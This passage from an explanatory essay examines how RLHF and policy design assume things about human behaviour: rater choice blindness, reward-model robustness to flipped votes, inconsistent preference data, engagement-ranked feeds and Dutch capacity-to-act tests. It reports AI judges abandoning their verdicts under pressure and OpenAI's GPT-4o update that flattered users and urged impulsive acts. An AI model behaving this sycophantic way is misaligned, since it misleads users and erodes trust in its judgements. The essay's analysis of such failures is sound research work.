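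In 42 of the 200 cases (21%), people defended the swapped answer with reasons drawn from its text. In 69 cases (34.5%), their reasons matched the answer they had originally chosen, although they didn't report the swap. In another 71 (35.5%), the justifications were too vague to classify, such as "Good response. I like it". Language models first sorted the justifications, and Wu says that all the classifications were then checked by hand.

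Wu presents these results as a challenge to the assumption that raters have stable preferences, but they are better evidence that people don't keep track of their choices. A rater could have a good reason for a vote and forget it a moment later, particularly after reading many unfamiliar texts, and the vote would still be informative. Some raters may also have noticed the swap and thought it wasn't worth mentioning. Testing stability would require showing people the same pair twice and comparing their votes, which Wu leaves to future work.

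Some developers ask raters to explain their votes, partly to check that they are paying attention. The experiment shows that people can write a fluent explanation for an answer they rejected, so such an explanation is weak evidence that a rater considered the vote. Developers also cannot count on raters to notice if software records their votes the wrong way round.

### Choice blindness in AI judges

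Wu gave 15 language models a similar test on 200 pairs each. After a model chose an answer and explained why, the next message calmly thanked it for choosing the other answer and asked for more detail. Nine models accepted this false statement in at most 1.5% of cases, and the other six in 4% to 33%.

The nine models still had their earlier choice and reasoning in their input, while the human participants had to rely on memory, so this doesn't make the models better than people at knowing their own preferences. When Wu limited the first reply to a choice without reasons, acceptance of false statements rose significantly in four of the 15 models. In DeepSeek-R1 it rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models still caught nearly every false statement.

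Pressure had a much larger effect. When the message correctly stated the model's choice but said the other answer was much better and asked it to reconsider, the median model switched to that answer 91% of the time. Thirteen models took this test under the intended conditions. So most of the judges could find their earlier choice in the text, but abandoned it when someone disagreed.

A developer who uses an AI judge normally records its first verdict without arguing, so these failures matter mainly when the judge sees other opinions, for example in a conversation where the user has already praised one answer. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and they varied so much that the results are weak evidence about any particular newer judge.

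### How many wrong votes a reward model absorbs

Wu reversed a random share of the recorded choices in the same dataset, which has about 160,000 training pairs, to see how swapped votes would affect training. The reward models were small, with 86 million and 2 billion parameters. The standard check on a reward model is its accuracy, which is how often it scores the answer raters chose above the other one in pairs held back from training.

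Reversing some of the choices had little effect on accuracy. In the smaller model, accuracy fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of the choices reversed and by 4.5 points with 30% reversed. But the average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected answers halved with 16% reversed in the smaller model and with 33% reversed in the larger one.

The Bradley-Terry formula explains why the two measures separate. If 73.1% of raters prefer B to A, the gap is 1. Reversing 30% of the votes at random leaves B with

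0.731 × 0.7 + 0.269 × 0.3 = 59.2%

of the votes, which corresponds to a gap of 0.37. B still has the higher score, so accuracy doesn't change, although the lead is much smaller. A smaller lead isn't always a problem, because a developer can compensate for gaps that all shrink equally by weakening the penalty that holds the policy near its starting point.

With 10% of the choices reversed, the smaller model ranked about 11% of the test pairs differently. Nearly as many pairs changed from wrong to right as from right to wrong, so its accuracy hardly fell, and a developer who looked only at accuracy would miss the changes.

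Which votes are wrong also matters. When Wu reversed the 30% of pairs with the largest difference in score, most of the signal remained. Reversing the 30% with the smallest difference nearly destroyed it. AI judges were more likely to accept a false statement about their choice when their original preference was weak, so errors may be concentrated in the close pairs. The experiment with people did not test this.

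Finally, Wu had a language model write 64 answers to each of 200 requests and used the corrupted reward models to pick the best. Wu measured quality with the reward model trained on the original votes. The benefit of picking shrank as corruption increased and vanished when half the votes were reversed, because such votes contain no information. The scores that the corrupted models gave their chosen answers kept rising as there were more answers to choose from. This would happen with any scoring rule, even a random one, so a developer should not treat it as a sign of success.

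### Where people differ from the simulations

The simulated people in earlier studies followed one fixed rule. In the delivery game, the rule that real people followed changed with the question, the display and their training. A β fitted to votes under one protocol may therefore be wrong under another, even with the same raters and the same goal.

Simulations by Hong and colleagues suggested that ordinary errors in the human model do limited harm. Wu's results support this for random mistakes but not for mistakes that cluster on close pairs. The studies measured different things, so they do not directly contradict each other, but Wu's results are a reason to distrust simulations that treat raters' mistakes as evenly spread noise.

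The findings conflict more clearly on whether predicting people better leads to better rewards. In Knox and colleagues' experiments, the regret model predicted people better and also produced better rewards. Milli and Dragan had found that a model that was good at predicting how people teach a robot could still lead to slightly worse inferences, and the partial return training had a similar result. Developers therefore have to test the learned reward as well as how well the model predicts people.

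None of these experiments trained a language model on its participants' votes, so it is uncertain how far the results apply to such models. The difference between partial return and regret largely disappears when raters judge a single complete answer, because there is no later behaviour to consider. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues expect this difference to matter for systems that act over many steps. Suppose the letter-checking assistant's first reply only asks which company the user is applying to. This reply is worse than a paragraph of praise if judged by what it has achieved so far, but it may be the best possible start if judged by regret, provided that the assistant will use the user's answer to find the mistake. A rater who doubts that the assistant will do this may still prefer the praise.

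## Evidence from preference datasets and deployed systems

Wu's experiment with swapped answers did not show whether people would vote the same way if they saw the same pair twice. Some datasets happen to contain such repeats. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, searched for inconsistent ratings in two datasets. They argue that developers should find out whether raters' responses are preferences at all before deciding how to combine them.

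This doubt comes from survey research. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse found that people who answered the same political question months apart often gave answers that looked random. Many seemed to have no opinion but answered anyway. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes. Ghafouri and colleagues place them at one end of a spectrum, because they reveal nothing about what a rater values, and genuine preferences at the other. Between the two they place constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever seems relevant and which might differ the next day. They treat misread instructions and careless clicks separately, as measurement errors.

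A developer can look for non-attitudes by repeating an item in a later session, and for constructed preferences by rewording it. Swapping the order of two answers exposes raters who favour whichever comes first. Asking about several items that involve the same value shows whether a rater has a coherent position on it. But none of these checks can detect a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "comforting" when the developer meant "informative", because her answers would be consistent.

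### Do changed scores show that a preference is missing?

In PRISM, one of the two datasets, people scored chatbots' replies on a scale up to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which a person's scores for the same reply from the same model differed by at least 15 points. One participant scored a chatbot's friendly response to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another scored a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other. The researchers classified 25 of the cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement faults and one as a genuine but unsettled view.

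These labels depend on the researchers' judgement of whether anyone could have a preference about the content. They thought nobody could have one about greetings and thanks, so they labelled all 18 changed scores on such exchanges as non-attitudes. The 44 cases also can't show how often people change their scores, because the researchers selected them for having changed. In a broader count, scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 similar pairs (20%). But in about half of those pairs the chatbot's two replies also differed, which may justify different scores.

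A changed answer is also weaker evidence of a missing preference than it seems. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a rater who values one answer 1 point above another chooses it 73.1% of the time. If she votes on the pair twice and has forgotten her first vote, she contradicts herself with probability

2 × 0.731 × 0.269 = 39%

A rater with no preference would make the same choice both times on 50% of repeated pairs, so it would take more than a hundred such pairs to distinguish them reliably from a rater with a weak preference. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend at least 15 to 20 repeated items per annotator, which could expose someone who clicks at random on easy pairs, but not someone whose preferences are weak. They accept that a person who chooses A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference that may be worth training on. Their stronger objection is that votes may vary with the wording or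 the order of the answers, and a reward model should not learn those effects.

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for wording effects in the other dataset, *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), using three pairs of requests that they considered equivalent. In *PluriHarms*, 100 people rated how harmful each of 150 requests to an AI system was, from 0 to 100.

| Subject of the two requests | Average rating, first wording | Average rating, second wording | Raters whose two scores differed by more than 30 points |
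|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24.2% |

Large differences were about as common for the app as for the reactor. For the app, individual scores moved in both directions and cancelled out, as the standard formula assumes errors will. For the reactor, the second wording lowered the average by 15 points, which hiring more raters would not correct. However, the two reactor requests may not be equivalent. One is about how to increase reactivity rapidly while "ignoring alarms", and the other is about how to maximise power while suppressing automatic shutdown. A single researcher made these judgements, and there were only three pairs. PluriHarms also contains ratings of requests rather than votes between answers, so it is only indirect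 evidence about the data that reward models usually train on.

### Filtering out inconsistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing highly inconsistent annotators, an obvious response to inconsistency, reverses the majority's harm verdict for 18.6% of the requests in PluriHarms and shifts average ratings by 13.2 points.

The paper's appendix supports smaller effects. The 13.2 points are the difference between the more consistent half of the annotators and the less consistent half, so removing the less consistent half would shift the overall average by only about 6.6 points. The researchers also simulated panels of five annotators who voted on whether each request scored above 50. Drawing the panels only from the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 requests (11.3%), and drawing them only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. The two sum to 28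 requests, or 18.7%, which may be where the published figure comes from.

Inconsistency also has a different meaning in this analysis, because nobody in PluriHarms rated the same request twice. The researchers sorted the requests into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated

inconsistency = variance of a person's ratings within a theme / average variance of the same number of her ratings drawn at random

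One annotator might rate every request about self-harm at 90, while another gives 20 to a question about how to recognise the warning signs and 90 to a request for methods. The first counts as perfectly consistent, although the second may have read more carefully. Li and colleagues deliberately included requests at every level of harm, so careful readers should give varied ratings within a theme. Some of the "consistent" annotators may have been treating whole topics as harmful, which could help explain why they gave higher ratings overall. Ghafouri and colleagues instead interpret the pattern as a sign that unstable judgements are biased towards permissiveness. We can't tell which explanation is right from these ratings alone, but we could find out by asking people to rate the same requests again.

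Whether filtering removes minority views depends partly on what counts as a minority. Ghafouri and colleagues found that age, sex, politics and other traits hardly predicted inconsistency, so the filter probably wouldn't exclude a whole demographic group. But it would exclude many people who judge harm leniently, whatever their group. Li and colleagues found that men, liberals and people with more education were somewhat more likely to give lenient ratings, while people who had experienced more online abuse tended to rate more harshly. These and other personal traits explained only about 2% of the variation in ratings, compared with 27% for the content of the requests.

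A filter that uses repeated items would be fairer, because someone with an unusual but firm opinion would give the same answer twice. It could still remove people who see merit on both sides of a question. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown whether filtering or reweighting raters in this way produces a better reward model.

### Votes from distressed raters

A rater's mental state might also affect her ratings. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that raters under sustained strain come to prefer responses that offer immediate comfort and validation over responses that move on to practical help. If many raters work under the same conditions, their ratings could shift in the same direction.

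The paper presents the proposal as a hypothesis and does not test it on any votes. It cites evidence about the working conditions of content moderators and people who label harmful material, including repeated exposure to violent content, heavy workloads and little psychological support. It notes that there is much less public evidence about people who compare chatbot answers.

Their mathematics shows what would follow if they were right. Let f be the share of votes that people cast under strain, and let δ be the amount by which strain raises the chance of voting for the comforting answer. The recorded share of votes is then

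share for the comforting answer = p₀ + f × δ

where p₀ is the share without strain. In one of their examples, f is 20% and δ is 15 percentage points, so an even split becomes 53% to 47%. The reward model then scores the comforting answer 0.12 higher. With a drift penalty of τ = 0.1, an assistant that would otherwise have given the two answers equally often would give the comforting one about 77% of the time. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk chose these values of f and δ for illustration, so the example shows that a small bias could matter, not that one exists.

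Raters who share an employer and a schedule may make similar errors. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 and their votes have a correlation of 0.1 within each group, they provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. The correlation doesn't change the average bias, but it makes the result look more certain than it is. Nobody has directly measured this correlation among RLHF raters.

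A company with raters' identities and timestamps could check whether votes drift towards comforting answers after exposure to disturbing material. Drift alone wouldn't show that the material caused it, because later tasks may differ and raters may be learning what the customer likes. Randomly assigning raters to disturbing or neutral material before they vote would be a better test, but it raises ethical problems. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have planned a pilot study on three versions of an open model, Tulu 3 8B. It would test their measures of comforting language, but not whether human distress causes such language. GPT-4o rather than people rated the newly generated comparisons in that model's training data.

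### Agreement, length and style

Sharma and colleagues provide more direct evidence that raters favour agreement. They analysed existing human preference data and found that people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's views (cited in Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk). Shapira and colleagues proved that training can amplify this kind of bias.

To explain why raters prefer answers that agree with the user, an analyst must know which answers were true as well as which ones won. Users are often right, so an answer that agrees with them may win because it is accurate. If agreeing answers still win when the user is wrong, accuracy can't be the reason, although raters might share the user's mistake rather than enjoy the flattery.

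Length poses a similar problem, including on public websites where visitors vote between the answers of two anonymous chatbots. Suppose chatbot B's answers are 200 words longer than chatbot A's and win 73.1% of the votes, so that B leads by 1 point. An analyst can add length to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(B preferred to A) = σ(r(B) − r(A) + w × extra length of B)

and estimate w from votes on many chatbots. If every 100 extra words are worth 0.3 points, length accounts for 0.6 of B's lead. The remaining 0.4 implies that B would win only 60% of the votes against equally long answers.

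The adjusted figure describes the votes correctly, but it doesn't establish which chatbot is better. The analyst is right to subtract the 0.6 points if visitors are simply impressed by long answers, but doing so penalises B for being useful if the longer answers contain a step that visitors needed. The same goes for headings, bullet points and a friendly tone. A researcher could find out more by changing one feature at a time, for instance by padding an answer with sentences that add nothing and checking whether it gains votes. In the letter example, a researcher can't tell from the 731 votes for B whether raters liked its length or warmth, or overlooked the missing correction.

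### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT. Three days later, OpenAI began withdrawing the update because the model had become too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

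The update added a reward signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each reply. Using this signal assumes that a thumbs-up means the reply was good for the user. OpenAI had some reason to believe this, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But a user may well press thumbs-up on a reply that praises his application letter before he discovers that the letter names the wrong company.

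OpenAI's explanation is that the new signal and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 1 point above a flattering one, while the signal from users scores the flattering answer 2 points higher. If the main signal has all the weight, the honest answer leads by 1. If the developer gives 60% of the weight to the main signal and 40% to users, the honest answer's lead becomes

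0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.2

and training favours flattery, although most of the weight is still on the main signal.

OpenAI's pre-release checks did not stop the update. The standard tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good, but none of the tests used to approve a release measured sycophancy. A trial with a small number of users suggested that people liked the new model. OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so this check relied on the same assumption as the new reward. If users give flattery a thumbs-up, a more flattering model will do better in both training and the trial.

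Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. Their evidence was more independent because they compared the model with written principles for its behaviour and with their own sense of how it should respond. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' positive response and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

The company restored the previous version and said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also said it would treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, even when user trials look good. It promised to give more weight to testers' impressions and, in some cases, to let volunteers try a model before release. OpenAI had said in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it would revise how it used feedback to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That could help with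 the letter, because the user may have learned about his mistake by the time someone asks whether he is satisfied. But it still assumes that he connects the rejection with the assistant's advice.

The case is good evidence that favourable user ratings can accompany behaviour that the developer itself considers harmful. It is weaker evidence that the thumbs-up signal caused the behaviour. OpenAI initially blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Its fuller account, published a few days later, was more cautious and also mentioned changes to how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they might have contributed to the problem. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that this happened broadly. Neither account compares the same model trained with and without the thumbs-up signal,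 which would be needed to isolate the cause. The simulations by Williams and Carroll showed that training on users' approval can produce manipulative behaviour on its own, so OpenAI's suspicion of the thumbs-up signal is plausible.

### What Twitter users engaged with and what they wanted

Ranking a social media feed by engagement relies on a similar assumption, that people want more of whatever they react to. Milli, Carroll and colleagues tested it on Twitter by asking users directly (*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, 2023).

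In February 2023, 806 American Twitter users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets in their personalised feeds. As a baseline, the researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each person followed. This helps separate the effect of the ranking from the effect of people's choices about whom to follow. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order and said, for each one, whether they wanted Twitter to show them similar tweets.

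Overall, people rated the tweets chosen by the algorithm 0.06 standard deviations higher than the baseline tweets, but they rated the political tweets it chose 0.18 standard deviations lower. Those differences are small, but the algorithm had a larger effect on the tone of the feed. Its tweets expressed more anger than the baseline tweets (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies (by 0.24). They also left readers feeling worse about their political opponents.

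Twitter's own experiments had shown that people spend more time on the platform when it ranks tweets by engagement. Time spent and stated wishes therefore conflict for political content, and the study can't establish which better reflects what people want. Economists often trust behaviour more than survey answers, because people may say what they think a researcher wants to hear. A participant might enjoy angry political tweets and be reluctant to admit it, or she might read them compulsively and sincerely wish that Twitter would stop showing them.

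The study has other limits. The participants were younger than Twitter users in a national survey and more likely to be Democrats. They judged tweets one at a time in a questionnaire rather than while scrolling through a feed. Because the researchers looked at each feed at a single point in time, they couldn't measure how the ranking changes what people write or whom they follow.

Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed based on stated preferences, using each person's ten favourites from the roughly 20 tweets she had rated. This feed was less angry and less partisan than the one Twitter had chosen, mainly because it left out tweets from the reader's political opponents and attacks on her own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. Replacing engagement with stated preferences can therefore reduce anger and partisanship, but it may also show readers less from their opponents,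 although a larger pool of tweets might have included more civil ones from opponents. The journal version, by Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), reports that experts from seven platforms agreed that using surveys about individual posts in ranking can improve user retention. However, stated preferences are harder to predict because platforms have far fewer survey answers than clicks.

A more recent study suggests that some kinds of engagement are better evidence than others. For *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) recruited 715 American users of X in autumn 2024 and asked them about their basic values, such as tradition, caring for others and independence. A language model then identified the values expressed in posts from their feeds. Posts from accounts the users followed tended to match the users' values,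 with an average rank correlation of 0.30, but for posts the algorithm promoted, the correlation was −0.15.

People usually liked or reposted things that fitted their values. Their replies had little correlation with their values (0.06 for Republicans and −0.07 for Democrats), perhaps because people often reply to disagree. Yet Epstein and colleagues note that the code Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. They suggest that this creates a feedback loop in which people argue with posts they dislike, the algorithm counts the replies as interest, and it shows them more such posts.

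The data fit this explanation but don't establish it. Only 149 participants provided usable engagement records, and only about 65 of their 961 actions (6.8%) were replies. A repeat of the study found a similar gap between the parties, but Republicans' values correlated slightly positively with the promoted posts. Different users also see different posts, so the gap might reflect what was popular on X at the time more than how X used anyone's replies. X could test the proposed loop by giving replies less weight for a random group of users and checking whether their feeds moved closer to their stated values.

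## How lawmakers' assumptions about behaviour are audited

Twitter's weights made sense only if people reply to posts they want to see more of. Laws depend on assumptions about behaviour too. A fine for late tax returns works only if people know the deadline, can meet it and would rather file on time than pay. Scholars of law and public policy have developed methods for finding such assumptions, and the Dutch government has tried for several years to check one such assumption before new laws take effect.

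*Homo Juridicus* (Van Rooij, 2020) argues that shaping future conduct is one of law's most important functions, but that research on how law does this has not been central to legal thinking or education. It presents four findings that conflict with what lawyers tend to take for granted. Researchers have not settled whether punishment deters people. Most people don't know the legal rules. People respond to what others do when deciding whether to comply, rather than deciding on their own. And they are not always free to choose, because they may have no opportunity to break the law.

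These findings affect the choice of remedy. If drivers don't know the speed limit on a road, a higher fine won't slow them down, but a speed limiter in the car would, because it removes the opportunity to speed. The evidence that punishment deters people is inconclusive, but that doesn't show that punishment fails.

Van Rooij also works on a project at UvA C-LAB, a University of Amsterdam research group, about what lawyers believe about behaviour. It covers prosecutors, regulators and companies' in-house lawyers, whose jobs include reducing misconduct. The researchers compare these lawyers' beliefs with scientific findings and study what makes the beliefs vary, such as how lawyers learn their profession. Such research could show that prosecutors put too much faith in punishment, but not what a particular law assumes, because the people who wrote that law may have believed something else.

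### Five policy tools and what they assume

Even a short legal rule can involve many assumptions. Under the Dutch Participation Act, people on social assistance have needed complete and verifiable records to prove that gifts they received should not count as income. *Doendenken* (Jacobs, Bogičević and Gruijters, 2025) recounts the case of a woman whose mother regularly brought her a bag of groceries. The municipality demanded €7,039.96 from her, and in 2021 an appeals court ruled that she had to repay €2,835.41.

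A government can try to get people to report gifts in several ways. In 1990 the political scientists Anne Schneider and Helen Ingram divided policy tools into five types, according to why people are expected to comply. Leeuw and Waltermann (2022) summarise the types in *On Identifying Assumptions Underlying Legal Arrangements*. The examples in the table are invented.

| Tool | Assumption about people | Example for the reporting of gifts |
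|---|---|---|
| Authority | They do what they are told if they consider the authority legitimate | A legal duty to report |
| Incentive | They respond to tangible gains and losses | A fine for failing to report |
| Capacity | They will act once they have the necessary information, skills or resources | A phone app for recording gifts |
| Symbolic and hortatory | Appeals to symbols and values change what they do | A campaign about fairness to taxpayers |
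| Learning | They don't yet know what needs to be done or what is possible | Trials of different reporting methods in several towns |

The gift rule combined authority with an incentive, because recipients who didn't report gifts might have to repay money. Neither tool helps someone who doesn't know that groceries count as a gift. An evaluator can therefore use the type of tool to decide where to start looking for a mistaken assumption, but not to determine whether there is one.

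### Espoused theory and theory in use

A law's preamble, explanatory memorandum and parliamentary debates are the obvious places to look for its assumptions, but Leeuw and Waltermann warn that they may reveal only the espoused theory, the reasoning lawmakers claim to follow. The theory in use is the reasoning lawmakers act on, which an observer has to infer from what they do. For example, a minister might say that the government trusts people on benefits, then propose a rule that makes them prove where their groceries came from.

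An evaluator identifies the theory in use by looking for the assumptions that best explain the rule. This method is controversial because philosophers disagree about what makes one explanation better than another. Members of a parliament may also support the same rule for conflicting reasons, and a rule can fit several combinations of aims and assumptions about behaviour. For example, a parliament might impose a strict duty to keep records because it overestimates how well people keep accounts, or because it expects them to struggle and hopes this will discourage claims. Evidence that people keep poor records would give the parliament a reason to change the rule only in the first case.

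Evaluators may also mistake their own gut feelings for the lawmakers' assumptions, so Leeuw and Waltermann want evaluators to show how they reached their conclusions. Leeuw and Waltermann cite a 2019 study by Giesen and colleagues, which examined whether eleven assumptions in Dutch case law had enough empirical support but didn't discuss how the researchers had identified those assumptions.

Some assumptions behind a law are values or definitions rather than claims about cause and effect. The gift rule assumes that social assistance should be a last resort, which is a value. Treating a bag of groceries as income is a decision about what "income" covers, so no experiment could refute it. Officials who apply a law add their own assumptions. The municipality based its demand partly on standard figures for household grocery spending, which may not match what this mother put in the bag.

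### Reconstructing the theory behind the gift rule

Leeuw and Waltermann combine earlier evaluation methods into a seven-step procedure. They illustrate parts of it with a World Bank anti-corruption programme, but it applies equally well to the gift rule.

The evaluator first describes the arrangement's goals, the people it addresses and the type of tool involved. The immediate goal of the gift rule is that municipalities learn about gifts and can take them into account. The more distant goal is that social assistance remains a safety net for people without other means.

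The next step is to examine the setting, for which Leeuw and Waltermann recommend a checklist by the sociologist Ray Pawson. It includes the choices people make, how officials carry out the rule, the rule's history and other rules that compete with it. The Dutch government describes people on social assistance as a vulnerable group, many of whom have several problems at once. Municipalities were sometimes unsure whether they were required or only allowed to reclaim money. A government study rated the complexity of social assistance at 4.3 on a scale from 0 to 10, compared with 2.2 for the state pension.

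In the third step, the evaluator collects statements about why the rule should work. These can come from official documents, interviews, messages between offices and social media. Phrases such as "it is evident that" or "the only way to solve this problem" deserve particular attention because people tend to use them when they take a mechanism for granted.

The fourth step is to rewrite the statements as if-then claims, which makes it obvious that they are hypotheses. The evaluator then supplies the missing "because" in each claim, which the philosopher Stephen Toulmin called the warrant. Leeuw and Waltermann give the example of someone who predicts that an organisation won't improve next year because it hasn't improved in the last five. The unstated warrant is that past performance is the best predictor of future performance. For the gift rule, the result might look like this:

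| If-then claim | Missing "because" | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| If the law requires records, recipients will keep them | They know about the duty and can keep accounts even in a difficult period | Many recipients have never heard of the duty, or start keeping records and give up |
| If recipients keep records, they will include groceries from relatives | They think of groceries as a gift with a value in euros | Shown a list of examples, most recipients say that groceries don't count |
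| If municipalities reclaim money, recipients will report more gifts | They hear about such cases and expect to be caught | Reporting does not rise after a well-publicised case |

In the sixth step, the evaluator turns the warrants into if-then claims as well and charts how they connect. The chart for the gift rule is a chain of five links. A recipient has to know about the duty, recognise the groceries as a gift, estimate their value, write it down and report it. If 90% of the people who reach each link succeed at it, only 59% complete all five, even though each assumption looks reasonable.

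The last step is to check whether the claims are consistent and fit the evidence. An evaluator can collect new data, consult published reviews, or show the reconstruction to experts and users and revise it after their comments. The evaluator can also construct an opposing theory, for example that the duty to report makes relatives stop helping or makes recipients hide the help. Leeuw and Waltermann point out that the evaluator is checking at this stage whether the reconstruction is accurate, not whether the lawmakers were right. An evaluator who confuses the two may refute a theory that nobody held. Leeuw and Waltermann also acknowledge that the evaluator may still miss some assumptions.

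The same analysis is useful for judging a bill the Dutch government introduced in June 2024, which would exempt the first €1,200 of gifts in each calendar year. Most recipients would then have nothing to record, but Jacobs and colleagues note that people near the limit would have to keep track of what they receive. Groceries worth €20 a week add up to €1,040 a year, which is below the limit, but at €25 a week they add up to €1,300 and exceed it. The chain of assumptions might therefore still apply to families like the one in the court case.

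### The Dutch capacity-to-act test

A full reconstruction takes time, and a ministry may prepare many bills in a year. The Netherlands has tried a shorter check that focuses on whether people can do what a law requires. The check comes from *Why knowing what to do is not enough* (English title), a 2017 report by the Scientific Council for Government Policy (WRR), an advisory body. The WRR argued that the government had long overestimated people's capacity to act (*doenvermogen*), their ability to make a plan, get started, persevere and cope with setbacks. This capacity differs from intelligence or education, and highly educated people can also leave letters unopened during a divorce or after losing a job.

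The WRR's *Doenvermogentoets*, the capacity-to-act test itself, asks whether legislation makes realistic assumptions about the mental burden that citizens can bear. Three questions concern how officials prepared the proposal: whether they tried it out on citizens, whether they included all the relevant groups, and whether they consulted other evidence, such as experience with similar rules. The remaining questions fall under four headings:

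- Mental burden: how much information people have to process, which deadlines they have to watch, and whether a default could spare them from acting.
- Accumulation: what other schemes demand of the same people, and whether the rule is likely to affect them during a stressful event in their lives.
- Inaction and mistakes: what happens if someone doesn't open the letter, and whether a small error has large consequences or is easy to correct.
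- Help: whether there is an accessible place to go for assistance, and whether officials look for people in trouble at an early stage.

In 2018 the government made capacity to act one of the quality requirements for new policy and legislation. It is now one of 22 such requirements in the Policy Compass, the government's standard procedure for developing policy. The WRR later held two expert sessions with the justice ministry and published a guide, *Capacity to act*, to help officials apply the idea.

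The Dutch childcare benefits affair made the subject politically urgent. The tax authority had wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters and made them repay large sums, sometimes because of small errors. In *Motie van het lid Verkerk c.s.* (2022), ten senators, including Verkerk and Van Apeldoorn, concluded from the affair that lawmakers systematically overestimate citizens' capacity to act. They asked the government for a robust, practical and validated test for tax bills and other legislation. They also cited an internal inquiry that found the Senate had paid too little attention to what parents could manage.

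This is only part of the explanation. The parents also suffered because officials suspected them of fraud, and a rule that is easy to follow doesn't protect people from unfounded suspicion. According to Jacobs and colleagues, the parliamentary inquiry's report on the affair hardly uses the term "capacity to act". The problem of repayments was also already known. When the government announced the new requirement in June 2018, it also dropped a bill under which the state would have paid childcare providers directly. It promised extra help for parents at higher risk of having to repay.

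### How officials use the test

Jacobs and colleagues evaluated the requirement on behalf of the justice ministry's research centre. They studied official documents and interviewed 33 officials from eight ministries and six agencies that carry out policy. Almost everyone liked the idea, but they disagreed about what it meant. Some officials took it to mean rules that people can follow, while others took it to mean personal service, humane treatment or restoring trust in government.

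The instructions let officials decide when, how and how thoroughly to consider people's capacity to act. No minister has overall responsibility for this, managers rarely ask about it, and officials don't formally have to account for what they have done. One interviewee described a legal department of 60 people that had only two behavioural experts.

Officials working on large reforms often had time to consult the people affected while the plans could still be changed. Those working on smaller measures, especially under political pressure, tended to fill in the test after the decisions had been made. The test therefore adds little when officials have consulted people early, and otherwise comes too late. Jacobs and colleagues warn that it can even do harm by creating the impression that someone has considered the matter properly. They recommend an analysis at the start of the process and a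 separate test near the end.

The interviews probably give too favourable a picture. The evaluators began with a government network of behavioural experts and asked each person to suggest others. Seven invitations went unanswered and five people declined, so those who took part were probably more interested in the subject than the average official.

Jacobs and colleagues report that a separate 2024 study by Koppenjan and colleagues found that ministries used the test in only 12% of 267 legislative proposals put out for online consultation. In 69% they tested the regulatory burden, and in 53% they checked whether agencies could carry out and enforce the proposal.

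| Ministry | Respondents reasonably or very familiar with the Policy Compass | Proposals with a capacity-to-act test |
|---|---|---|
| Social affairs | 75% | 37% |
| Education | 64% | 30% |
| Finance | 68% | 24% |
| Health | 38% | 7% |
| Justice | 82% | 3% |
| Interior | 41% | 0% |

Some proposals require nothing of citizens, so no ministry should be expected to use the test in all of its proposals. But even the ministry with the highest figure used it in little more than a third. The justice ministry's figure was low even though its officials knew the Policy Compass best and its own ministers had introduced the requirement, so lack of awareness doesn't explain it. Time and money may matter more. In another survey, of 200 officials who had attended an online seminar on capacity to act, about half said they had too little time, support or money to study how people would respond to a policy.

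### The government's reply and the missing yardstick

The cabinet replied on 19 June 2026 in a letter from the Staatssecretaris van Justitie en Veiligheid (2026), the state secretary for justice and security. Every ministry will write its own strategy for training staff, changing procedures and involving behavioural experts. Within five years, officials should consider behaviour as routinely as they consider law and economics. The government will report on the strategies in the first quarter of 2027 and review their implementation in the last quarter of 2028. It will decide only after that review whether further measures are needed to make the test less optional. The WRR had called for more binding rules in August 2025.

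Jacobs and colleagues had also recommended a yardstick for when a policy is "sufficiently doable", to replace the open-ended aim of making it "as doable as possible". The government agreed that a general yardstick would help but declined to adopt one, arguing that people and policy areas differ too much and that the weight given to doability is ultimately a political decision. It kept the open-ended aim so that people with less capacity to act would not get into trouble either. It expects better results from testing in advance whether the people concerned can and will do what a policy requires.

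This is a good argument against one yardstick for all legislation, but not against setting one for each law. If 30 of 200 people filled in a new form wrongly in a ministry's trial, the same rate would produce 60,000 mistakes in a scheme with 400,000 participants. Whether that is acceptable depends on whether a mistake means an extra phone call or the loss of a year's benefits. Politicians should make that decision, as the government maintains. But if their aim is "as doable as possible", no trial result would count as a failure. If they state beforehand how many mistakes they would accept, others can check whether the law meets that standard.

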